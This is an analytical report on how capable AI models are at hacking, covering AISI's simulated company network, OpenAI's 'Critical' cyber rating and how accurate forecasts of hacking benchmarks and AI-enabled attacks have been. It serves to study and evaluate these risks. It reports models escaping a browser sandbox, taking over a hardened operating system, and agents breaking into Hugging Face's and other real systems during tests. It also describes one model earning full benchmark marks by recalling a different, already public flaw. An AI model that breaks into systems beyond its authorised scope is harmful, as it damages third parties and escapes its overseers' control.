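If AISI gave Sol 12 attempts, its 12 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. Astra's 11 successes are compatible with any rate above 76%. The odds of success therefore rose at least elevenfold from Sol to Astra, but the counts set no upper limit on the increase.

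Failures on a pass-or-fail test also give little warning of a coming success, because a model scores zero whether it gets stuck at the start or just before the end. In this case, AISI's head said that the models solved the range the first time AISI tested them, so there were no earlier failures to look at.

Giving credit for each completed step provides earlier warning than counting only completed attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of completing each one, and a run ends at the first failure.

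| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A tester who made ten attempts with the 80% model would almost certainly see no completed attack. With the 90% model, the tester would still have a 70% chance of seeing none. But the average number of steps completed more than doubles between the two models, so a forecaster who counted steps would see progress well before the first completed attack.

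Real steps differ in difficulty, so a model can earn more partial credit while one hard step still blocks it every time. Counting steps also requires a known route. AISI can count them in "The Last Ones" because its designers laid out the chain. The designers of Zero Energy didn't lay one out, so testers would have to give credit for milestones that any route is likely to include, such as the first working login or control of one part of the network.

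Another solution is to average over many separate attacks. Irregular reports that on CyScenarioBench, its set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. Epoch AI collected earlier scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. The step from Sol to Astra was large here too, since the odds of success rose almost fourfold. But a forecaster can use the scores in between to compare this step with earlier ones, and Astra's 59% leaves room to measure the next model.

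A test can remain informative after the success rate reaches 100%, because testers can still compare time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took 36% as long and cost 39% as much as GPT-6 Astra, which came out two and a half months earlier. These figures depend partly on OpenAI's prices and server speed, so two models are far too few to establish a trend.

### How OpenAI reached its "Critical" rating

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only as High. It based GPT-6 Astra's higher rating on public tests, private tests and expert-led trials.

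The public tests were the weakest part of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench partly by relying on memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then got full marks by recalling and using a different flaw that was already public. On the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws, Astra did much better than Sol. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its exploits.

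A private test called Sandbox Bench provides better evidence on unknown flaws. It consists of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. OpenAI notes that other layers of protection surround this software. The results therefore show that Astra can find and exploit new flaws, but not that it can get through every layer of a well-protected system.

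The expert-led trials came closest to showing that a hardened target can be exploited. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself in parallel and search the web. Its first working attack on the browser took 29 hours, escaping the browser's sandbox and gaining control of the computer. Adapting the attack to the better-protected official release took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

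OpenAI writes that its experts ran "several" such trials on targets "including" a browser and an operating system, but it reports results only for these two, where the trials succeeded. If trials on other targets failed, the evidence for success against "many" systems is weaker than it looks. But OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate, since the rating brought delays and tighter restrictions on its product.

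OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the relevant tests as evaluations used "to inform the assessment", which is fair because the decision also depends on expert judgement. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. According to Constantin, AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both models.

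### Which parts of the definition does the evidence cover?

A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions for Critical, and OpenAI's case rests mainly on the one about zero-day exploits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. AISI's evidence is about whole attacks, so it doesn't repeat OpenAI's tests. It came out three months after OpenAI rated the first model.

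| Part of the definition | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws and develops working exploits | Attacks on a browser, an operating system and a database | Little |
| All severity levels | Full control of a computer in both of OpenAI's trials | Little |
| Many hardened critical systems | OpenAI's two trials; 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges | How many of the targets were hardened, and how many is "many" |
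| No human intervention | Experts gave no ideas or directions for research | Experts chose the targets and spotted the weaker browser build |
| Novel strategies for whole attacks | 23 successful runs on Zero Energy, with no planted route | Whether experts would call the strategies new |
| Hardened targets for whole attacks | Zero Energy's security controls | Missing patches, disabled protections and no human response |
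| Only a high-level goal | AISI gave the models an objective and nothing else | The objective was narrow |

The largest gap in the condition on exploits is the number of hardened systems. FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, but some of its targets are much more hardened than others. Astra exploited the latest release of a widely used database in a way that could have let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. It also exploited a browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a further exploit to escape it.

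Irregular saw no success against "fully hardened" targets, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category, Elite. This is the best evidence against a generous reading of the rating, but it doesn't prove that such targets are out of reach. If Astra had one attempt at each challenge, seven failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. In OpenAI's own browser trial, a model also got through the enclosure that Irregular had removed.

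The rating is well supported if "many" means a handful of important systems, but it would need much more evidence if "many" means most of the world's best-protected systems. For whole attacks, the answer depends on whether a network counts as hardened when nobody is responding to its alarms.

### What companies found with Mythos Preview

Before Astra, Anthropic found in tests on real software that Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into an exploit that runs any code the attacker chooses, even with little information about the flaw. Earlier models could rarely do this. Mythos Preview also found subtle flaws that had gone undetected for years in heavily tested software.

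Epoch AI collected reports from companies that used Mythos Preview to check their own products. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it on par with elite security researchers but said that it found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and other leading models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

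The ability to combine minor flaws matters for hardened targets because companies usually fix the most serious flaws first and may leave minor ones for months. A system with no known serious flaws can therefore still be open to a serious attack if a model can combine its minor ones.

These reports are useful because professionals checked the findings on their own code. But the companies were Anthropic's partners, and they didn't report how an older model performed with the same time and money. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result only partly weakens the case for Mythos Preview.

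The most modest result was in curl, where Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found flaws "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Mythos Preview may have missed many flaws, or earlier searches may have left very few to find. The one it found could be the only flaw left, or it could be 2% of the total if there were 50.

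Searchers can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing independent searches. For example, one team might find 12 flaws and another 10, with five on both lists. The second team has then found five of the first team's 12. If it was equally likely to find each flaw, it has found about five twelfths of all the flaws. The total is therefore about 24, and about seven remain after both searches. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so both numbers are probably higher. One minor finding in curl is too little for such an estimate.

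The curl results suggest that repeated searches by AI can leave fewer flaws for the next model to find. If so, a defender who searches first may be able to keep pace with better models, at least in code that receives this much attention. The results don't show that a hardened target resisted attack, because the maintainers were looking for flaws and the test didn't give the model a system to break into.

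### Would the models succeed against a defended organisation?

AISI's results could overstate or understate the danger to real organisations. The main reason to think they overstate it is that the tests had no defenders. A large organisation often has a security operations centre, a team that monitors alerts and can disconnect an infected machine or lock a stolen account. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges and Sol scored 51%, so Astra showed almost no improvement in stealth, even though it did much better than Sol on Zero Energy.

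Security staff have less time to catch a faster attack. Suppose, using an invented figure, that they have a 5% chance in each hour of noticing and expelling an intruder. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go unnoticed 11% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the figure would be 45%, and at its fastest time it would be 76%. A model could become much more dangerous to defended organisations by getting faster, even if it got no better at hiding. However, a model that experiments on protected services for hours might be much easier to spot than the 5% figure assumes.

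Other differences make Zero Energy easier than a real network. Turning on the disabled Windows protections might have blocked some routes, and fixing the router would have forced the models to break in through the outer machines. But the models might have found other routes. Their success in 23 out of 23 runs suggests that they could have handled a somewhat harder network, though every run used the same network with the same router mistake.

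However, many real organisations are less secure than Zero Energy, whose designers built it from scratch and followed many recommended practices. Real networks have forgotten accounts, employees whom an attacker can deceive, and old machines that people are afraid to switch off, all of which Zero Energy lacked. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on and which could make an attack easier or harder.

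Even organisations with security teams often miss intruders. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends "red teams", professionals who attack an organisation with its consent. In exercises at two operators of critical infrastructure, the red teams gained control over a whole network's accounts and computers at both. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are a tiny sample, but the exercises went very differently, as Geller (2026) writes in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, so a single success rate for "defended organisations" would hide large differences between them.

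AISI staff also spent two weeks using several leading models to search a staging copy of their own research platform for misconfigurations. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real issues. This was a defensive review, and nobody tried to break in. Still, if a government body that specialises in AI security had such problems, other organisations probably do too.

One unplanned test also took place before Astra's release, when AI agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym broke into real systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved. The incident shows that Hugging Face's defences didn't stop a model less capable than Astra, but a single case can't show how often such an attack would succeed.

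An attacker can also choose among many targets. If a run costs $168 and only one organisation in ten is vulnerable, the attacker would pay about $1,700 per success, as long as failed attempts have no other cost. The threat to organisations in general could therefore be serious even if most would survive an attack. The threat to one particular well-defended organisation is a separate question, closer to what "hardened target" means in OpenAI's definition.

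The NCSC has called for a response while this question is still unsettled. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The advice is sensible because better security is useful even if the models turn out to be easy to detect, but it isn't additional evidence that the models would succeed against defenders.

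### Which observations would decide it?

The cheapest useful experiment would be to repeat Zero Energy with the router fixed, current patches installed and all the Windows protections on. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs would cost about $2,000 in model usage, though AISI would also need staff time to make the protections work. If the model still succeeded every time, the faults in the first test would hardly matter, but if it never did, the earlier successes probably depended on those faults.

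We would learn more about real attacks from tests that include defenders. In May, AISI said that it was working on ranges with active defences. The most informative test would have the same security team face intrusions by an AI model and by human professionals, without knowing which was which. Testers could then compare how often each attacker succeeded and how soon the defenders noticed. If a model succeeded in every run without defenders but in only one in ten with them, that would show that undefended ranges greatly exaggerate the danger.

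Testers also need more networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs show that it can reliably defeat Zero Energy, but they provide only one example for estimating how many such networks it could defeat. If different teams designed ten networks to the same standard and a model defeated all ten, it could probably defeat at least 74% of networks of that kind. Forecasters could also follow the trend in scores between zero and ten.

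For real software, maintainers could give an older and a newer model the same code and the same budget, then confirm which reported flaws are real. This would separate the effect of a better model from the effect of greater spending, which the reports on Mythos Preview can't do. It would also help to wait a year and then count the flaws that later searches found in the version of curl Mythos Preview checked, to see how many it had missed.

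The most direct evidence would come from exercises like CISA's in which, with the organisation's consent, an AI model replaces the human red team. An organisation that is fully patched, monitors its network and has recently held off a skilled human team would be a hardened target by almost anyone's definition. If a model took over several such organisations without human help, that would leave little doubt that it can exploit hardened targets. Repeated failures would be harder to interpret, because the model might succeed with a better scaffold or a larger token budget.

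## How accurate were forecasts of cyber test results?

Few people published dated forecasts of hacking scores before the results were known. Most of those forecasts were too low, but several missed because of the same one or two models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent misses would.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best-documented forecasts come from AI Digest, a website with explainers and demonstrations of AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered its survey on how AI would progress by the end of 2025. The survey listed the current record on Cybench as 35%. The median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%.

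Respondents forecast most of the other tests more accurately. The table shows the results of an Epoch AI analysis. The last column divides the actual odds of success by the forecast odds, because a percentage point matters more near the maximum score.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Odds, result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
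| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

The 82% came from Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 puzzles and that the model solved 32. With the missing puzzle, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, so the omission hardly matters. Peters notes that the score counts single attempts, so repeated tries don't explain it.

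Epoch AI read the reasons given by a few dozen respondents and suggested two explanations for the forecasting errors. Some respondents thought of Cybench as a hard test and didn't extrapolate its past scores. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which would suggest that a model was dangerous and attract scrutiny. These respondents may have judged the models' abilities correctly but underestimated how open companies would be, an error that better trend-fitting would not have fixed.

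The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point of 35%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they didn't know, while the survey was running, that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents forecast 62%, which triples the odds of success from the 35% they were shown. Tripling the odds from 45% would have given 71%. If respondents reasoned from the number they saw, the old figure could account for about 9 of the 20 points by which their forecast was too low.

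Respondents had less recent evidence to use for Cybench than for some other tests. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with strong results in mathematics and software but none on Cybench. o3's FrontierMath score was already higher than the median forecast from earlier respondents, with a year left before the deadline. About two thirds of respondents answered after the announcement, so the final FrontierMath forecast was accurate largely because of the survey's timing.

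By May 2025, forecasters could also have made a better forecast for Cybench by using results from OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks, on which o1 had scored 23%, o3 58% and the company's research agent Deep Research 70%. If the odds of success on Cybench had risen by the same factors from o1's 45%, o3 would have scored 79% and Deep Research 86%. The two tests differ in set-up, so this is only a rough guide, but both estimates are much closer to 82% than the survey's forecast was.

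Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts were about as accurate overall as those of respondents who expected this later.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff did particularly well on Cybench. But they overestimated progress on other tests, such as SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Cotra, who came third in the whole survey, made forecasts that were too high on nearly every test except FrontierMath. The people who did best on Cybench may have done so because they expected fast progress in general, not because they understood hacking especially well.

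AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey in January 2026. Its forecasts are for the end of that year, so nobody can score them fully before January 2027.

### A 60% chance of a higher risk level

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a cyber risk level of Medium or higher by the end of 2025. OpenAI's framework at the time had four levels, from Low to Critical, and its models were at Low. The median estimate was 60%, and within months OpenAI rated Deep Research as Medium.

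A 60% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But one event is very little evidence of skill. Respondents also gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for model autonomy and a 30% chance that it would raise its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both happened. The average Brier score for the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

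Forecasts of this kind also depend on the company keeping its risk levels. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, which left a fourth question unanswered. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about biological and similar risks to go unanswered too, but it later resolved as "yes". They could settle the cyber question easily because Deep Research had been rated before the change.

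### An S-curve from April 2025

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) came much closer on Cybench by fitting an S-curve to past scores. The curve rose from 40% in December 2024 to 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. Dean wrote the forecast as background for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast.

Dean's 80% forecast was probably too low, even though Anthropic reported a score of 82% for Claude Opus 4.5. Dean was forecasting the score of the best model inside any company, with up to ten tries per puzzle and feedback after each one. Opus 4.5 was a released model and had only one try per puzzle, so the best internal model with ten tries would presumably have scored higher. Claude Mythos Preview completed every Cybench puzzle in April 2026, eight months earlier than Dean forecast.

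Dean also forecast the "hacking horizon", the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a top team of five would need. The forecast had it rising from 10 minutes in December 2024 to 50 minutes in December 2025 and five hours in December 2026. This implies a doubling time of 5.2 months in the first year and 4.6 months in the second, close to the 5.7 and 4.7 months that Lyptus and AISI later estimated.

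The task length Dean predicted is harder to check, because testers time individual experts rather than teams. Dean's fifty minutes for five people is about four hours of work. For a model released in February 2026, Lyptus measured a task length of 3.1 hours with a small token budget and 10.5 hours with a larger one. These results roughly match the prediction, although Dean meant real hacking tasks, which are usually harder than test puzzles.

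The AI 2027 scenario overestimated the pace of AI progress in general, but not on Cybench. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the scenario's numerical measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

### AISI's trend and Claude Mythos Preview

AISI says the exponential curve it fits to time horizons is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But governments will want to know what such a curve implies for the next few months, so it is worth checking how accurate the curve would have been as a forecast.

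Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. The horizon would reach about 27 minutes by April 2026 with AISI's November doubling time of 8 months, or about 40 minutes with its February doubling time of 4.7 months.

Claude Mythos Preview then solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. On the example success curve used earlier for time horizons, a model with a 40-minute horizon at 80% reliability would solve 32% of eight-hour tasks, or about two out of six. If success on each task were independent, such a model would solve all six only about once in a thousand times.

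The backtest starts from a single model, Sonnet 4.5, which may have been below the fitted line. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. If the line were twice as high, or the tasks took humans half as long as estimated, the chance of solving all six would still be only about 1%.

The perfect results also come from the newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and the early checkpoint might have exceeded the forecast by less. AISI reported these results in May, but using that date raises the faster forecast only from 40 to 46 minutes, so the later date explains very little of the error.

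AISI's July estimate for the best models was roughly two hours with the same token limit. If that estimate applies to Mythos Preview, the model was about seven months ahead of the faster trend. It had the same lead on Epoch AI's cyber index.

### How long Zero Energy was supposed to last

AISI also overestimated how long one of its own tests would hold up against AI models. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network (or "range"), in every completed run, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin quotes the post, which gives no date or probability, so the size of the error is unknown.

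The time it takes to build a test may explain part of the surprise. AISI built its harder ranges after April 2026, and Zero Energy took five months to build. It therefore can't have been ready much before September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon more than doubles in those five months.

For the range to last a year after completion, AISI would have needed to plan for 17 months of progress, or 3.6 doublings. If task length were all that mattered, it would have needed attacks about 12 times as long as the best model could manage when work began. Attacks three times as long would have been clearly beyond models at that point, but the finished test would have lasted less than three months.

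Zero Energy's designers were trying to make the range more secure, which is different from making the attack longer. They had no published trend for how quickly models would learn to get past stronger security controls, so they had to rely on judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which would have made it seem plausible that the range would remain a useful test for a long time.

### Do the errors lean one way?

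The table lists the forecasts of hacking test scores that can be compared with actual results, including Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of Cybench scores from general ability.

| Forecast | Made | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 82% in November 2025 | 20 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues: 66% on Cybench in January 2026 | February 2025 | 82% in November 2025 | At least 16 points too low |
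| Dean: 80% on Cybench in December 2025 | April 2025 | 82%, with fewer attempts | Probably too low |
| Dean: 100% on Cybench in December 2026 | April 2025 | Every puzzle solved in April 2026 | 8 months too late |
| AISI's 4.7-month trend: 40 minutes in April 2026 | Trend from February 2026 | About 2 hours | Threefold too low |
| AISI: Zero Energy to last "a lot longer" | No published date | Solved in the first tests of both Astra models | Too late, by an unknown amount |

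All six forecasts were too low or too late. If each were equally likely to err in either direction, six errors on the same side would happen only about 3% of the time. But the forecasts are far from independent. The first three all depend on Claude Opus 4.5's score on Cybench, the next two on Mythos Preview, and the last on the Astra models. That leaves three separate surprises, which would all fall on the same side by chance a quarter of the time. The record suggests that forecasters underestimate progress on hacking tests, but it is much too short to establish this.

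The errors were fairly similar when measured in time. The curve by Pimpale and colleagues reached 82% seven or eight months after a model did. Dean's forecast date for 100% was eight months late, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of AISI's trend. In the two Cybench forecasts, models reached the predicted scores after 50–60% of the predicted wait. A forecaster could use these errors to widen the early side of an interval, but making every date eight months earlier would rely heavily on results from two models.

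Forecasts of other AI tests were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The AI Digest survey and Pimpale and colleagues both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 143 people expected the best model to reach 164 on Epoch AI's general capability index by the end of April 2026, but it reached 159. The five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

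Experts surveyed about AI progress have tended to underestimate it. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey about AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier tests.

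When the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, compared with 4.2 months since late 2024. At that earlier rate, the horizon would have reached about six hours by the end of the year.

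The respondents were therefore forecasting a slowdown. By November, METR's horizon at 50% reliability had reached about a working week (40 hours). If the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as on the example curve, it was about eight hours, more than twice the experts' forecast. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but extending the trend would probably have been more accurate than the panel's forecast.

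This helps explain the low forecasts for hacking. Some respondents in the AI Digest survey also failed to extrapolate, and even extrapolating AISI's trend would have underestimated Mythos Preview. Companies' priorities may have mattered too. Some respondents forecast a high score on SWE-bench Verified because companies worked hard to raise it, but companies had put much less effort into raising Cybench scores.

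### Which forecasts are missing?

Forecasts that proved too high are harder to find, partly because people have more reason to write about surprises. De Zoete, for example, mentioned in a post how long AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to last, because the models had beaten that expectation.

Forecasts of dates can also look too slow if they are checked early, because an event that comes early settles the forecast at once, while one that comes late leaves it open until the predicted date has passed. Suppose forecasters expect ten tests to last 24 months each, but five last 16 months and five last 32. After 20 months, five forecasts have proved too slow and none too fast, even though the forecasters were right on average. Dean's forecast of 100% on Cybench was settled early in this way, eight months before the predicted date. The survey's forecasts of scores don't have this problem,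 because AI Digest assessed all of them at the end of the year.

The frontier series contains only models that set a record, so it omits disappointing releases. People also choose to backtest against Mythos Preview because it stood out. A fairer backtest would fix the dates in advance, for example the first day of every quarter, and compare the trend with the best model available on each date.

Medians also hide some high forecasts. Cotra's forecast for Cybench was probably above 82%, because Cotra overestimated the results of so many other tests, and others among the 421 respondents may have gone higher. Still, the median forecast from a group with high expectations of AI was 20 points too low.

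Testing institutes could improve this record with little effort. Before running a new model on a range, AISI could write down the probability that the model will succeed, then publish the forecast with the result, whether or not the result was surprising. Testing five models a year on three ranges would produce 15 forecasts. Their errors would still be correlated, since one unexpectedly good model can beat several ranges, but the record would also include forecasts that were too high.

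## How accurate were forecasts of AI hacking in the real world?

Official forecasters were mostly right about what attackers would use AI for, but they underestimated how soon AI could carry out most of an attack. Forecasters who expected no major disruption from AI-enabled state attacks in the first half of 2026 were right, as far as public reports show. By autumn 2026, models could exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected software, but officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

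Forecasts about attacks are harder to score than forecasts of test results, because victims may never notice an intrusion and investigators may be unable to tell whether the attacker used AI. Attacks also depend on attackers getting a capable model and choosing to use it.

### The NCSC's forecast from January 2024

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, bases its assessments on both classified intelligence and public sources. It expresses most judgements in standard phrases for ranges of probability. On the UK government's scale, "remote chance" means up to 5%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

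The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered roughly the following two years. The table lists its main judgements.

| Judgement | Phrase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Officials said so in 2024, but AI's share is unknown |
| AI makes it easier to research targets and deceive people | Almost certain | Probably right |
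| Only attackers with good data, expertise and money make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Fits the best-known case, a state-sponsored group |
| Attackers achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | The best-known case came to light in November 2025 |
| Criminals' use of AI adds to the ransomware threat | Likely | Plausible, but hard to measure |

Several of these predictions were safe because the NCSC also said that attackers of every type were already using AI. Later that year, the NCSC said in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks (NCSC, 2024). This supports the forecast, but it comes from the agency that made the forecast and is not a measurement.

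The NCSC also expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones, and that forecast has held up well. In November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, still said that the danger did not come from AI inventing new ways to attack.

The most specific judgements were about how much AI would help different attackers with each step. The NCSC expected AI to give skilled groups minimal help with moving through a network and to give novices none. It saw only a realistic possibility that AI would help even the most capable states with malware and exploits.

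A campaign that Anthropic disclosed 22 months later, in November 2025, suggests that these judgements were too low. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to conduct about 80–90% of an espionage campaign. The AI researched targets, exploited flaws and extracted data with little human help. One campaign doesn't show how much AI helped attackers in general, but it does show that AI help for a capable state was much more than a possibility.

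The NCSC assumed in its forecast that there would be no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. It didn't specify what would count as a breakthrough, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecast was wrong or its assumption didn't hold.

### Were fully automated attacks "unlikely"?

The NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. Some of its judgements cover the period to 2027, so the results below are provisional.

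| Judgement | Phrase | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get better at exploiting known flaws, and attack more systems that lack the latest patches | Almost certain | Officials had not yet seen a rise matching the number of new patches |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws is the most significant use of AI in hacking | Highly likely | Strong support from tests and record patching |
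| AI helps skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days, if they can adapt or build models | Highly likely | Models can do this in tests, but attackers' use is unclear |
| More attackers gain access to AI-enabled tools | Highly likely | Probably right, given better open-weight models |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences don't keep up | Realistic possibility | No agreed measure |
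| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Still far from true |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Depends on the meaning |

The judgement about finding and exploiting flaws was the most useful because it identified the ability that later improved fastest. In October 2026, for example, governments and companies rushed out security updates after researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) describes PHP as vital to 70% of the world's websites.

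The NCSC expected the largest benefits to go to attackers who could adapt models or build their own. But GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, found and exploited zero-days without the attacker adapting it. Access to such a model may therefore matter more than the skill to build one.

Three developments bear on whether fully automated attacks were unlikely. The first was the campaign that Anthropic disclosed six months after the assessment. People did 10–20% of the work, which is consistent with the NCSC's prediction that skilled people would need to stay involved. But the percentage doesn't show whether their part was necessary, because someone who chooses the target and approves a few decisions may do very little of the work and still be indispensable.

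In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show that models can do this without an attacker directing them, though most of the intrusions were not very "advanced".

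In November, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. The attacks were automated from start to finish and involved original research, but nobody was defending the network.

The NCSC wrote that the "development" of such attacks was unlikely "to 2027". If development means that a model can carry one out in a realistic test, it had arguably happened by November 2026. If it means that hostile attackers use fully automated advanced attacks against real targets, none of these cases qualifies. A forecast of 30%, the middle of the range for "unlikely", gets a Brier score of 0.49 under the first reading and, if no such attack occurs by the deadline, 0.09 under the second. The deadline is also unclear, since "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

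Averaging the scores for all the judgements would hide this problem. If a forecaster gives ten events a 95% chance and an eleventh a 30% chance, and all eleven happen, the average Brier score is 0.047. That looks excellent, even though the forecaster misjudged the only difficult question.

### The dated claims in *AI 2027*

Dean's security supplement to *AI 2027* gave numbers and dates, so its forecasts are easier to check. It described the best AI inside a fictional leading US company and a fictional Chinese rival. Models did better on Cybench than Dean forecast, and the forecast of task length for December 2025 was roughly right. The table compares the other claims about hacking with the closest available evidence.

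| Claim | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that take five top hackers five hours, by December 2026 | A 20-hour attack completed in 6 of 10 attempts, by May 2026 | Possibly too late |
| 95% of the one-day tasks of one top hacker by December 2025, and of a team of three by December 2026 | 80% success on 16-minute tasks in September 2025, and on 14-hour tasks in July 2026 with more tokens | Too high for 2025, unproven for 2026 |
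| Chinese rival about six months behind in December 2026 | Open-weight models 4–7 months behind | Roughly right |
| Sabotage slows the Chinese company's AI progress by 2% and the US company's by 1% in December 2026 | No public measurements | Can't be scored |

Five people working for five hours do 25 hours of work, so Claude Mythos Preview's success on AISI's 20-hour network attack is close to what Dean expected for the end of 2026. But the attack was on a single network with weak defences, and Dean forecast success across all hacking tasks, many of which are harder.

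Dean overestimated how many top hackers AI could replace, partly because the calculation mixed two success rates. Dean defined replacing a team as completing 95% of its tasks, but calculated the team's size from the length of tasks that AI completes only half the time. For December 2026, Dean divided the 25 hours of work by an eight-hour day to get about three people. On the example success curve used earlier for time horizons, a model that completes half of all 25-hour tasks would reach 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes. AI would therefore become able to reliably replace even one top hacker for a day much later than the calculation suggests.

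The forecast for the Chinese company was more accurate. Dean expected that in December 2025 it would complete tasks that take a five-person team 12 minutes, and in December 2026 tasks that take the team two hours. Dean expected the US company to reach the first length 10–11 months earlier and the second six months earlier. Those lags are close to AISI's estimates for open-weight models (6 to 10 months for most of 2025, then 4 to 7), and the leading open-weight models in AISI's comparison were Chinese. The check is imperfect because Dean was comparing the companies' best internal models, which outsiders can't test.

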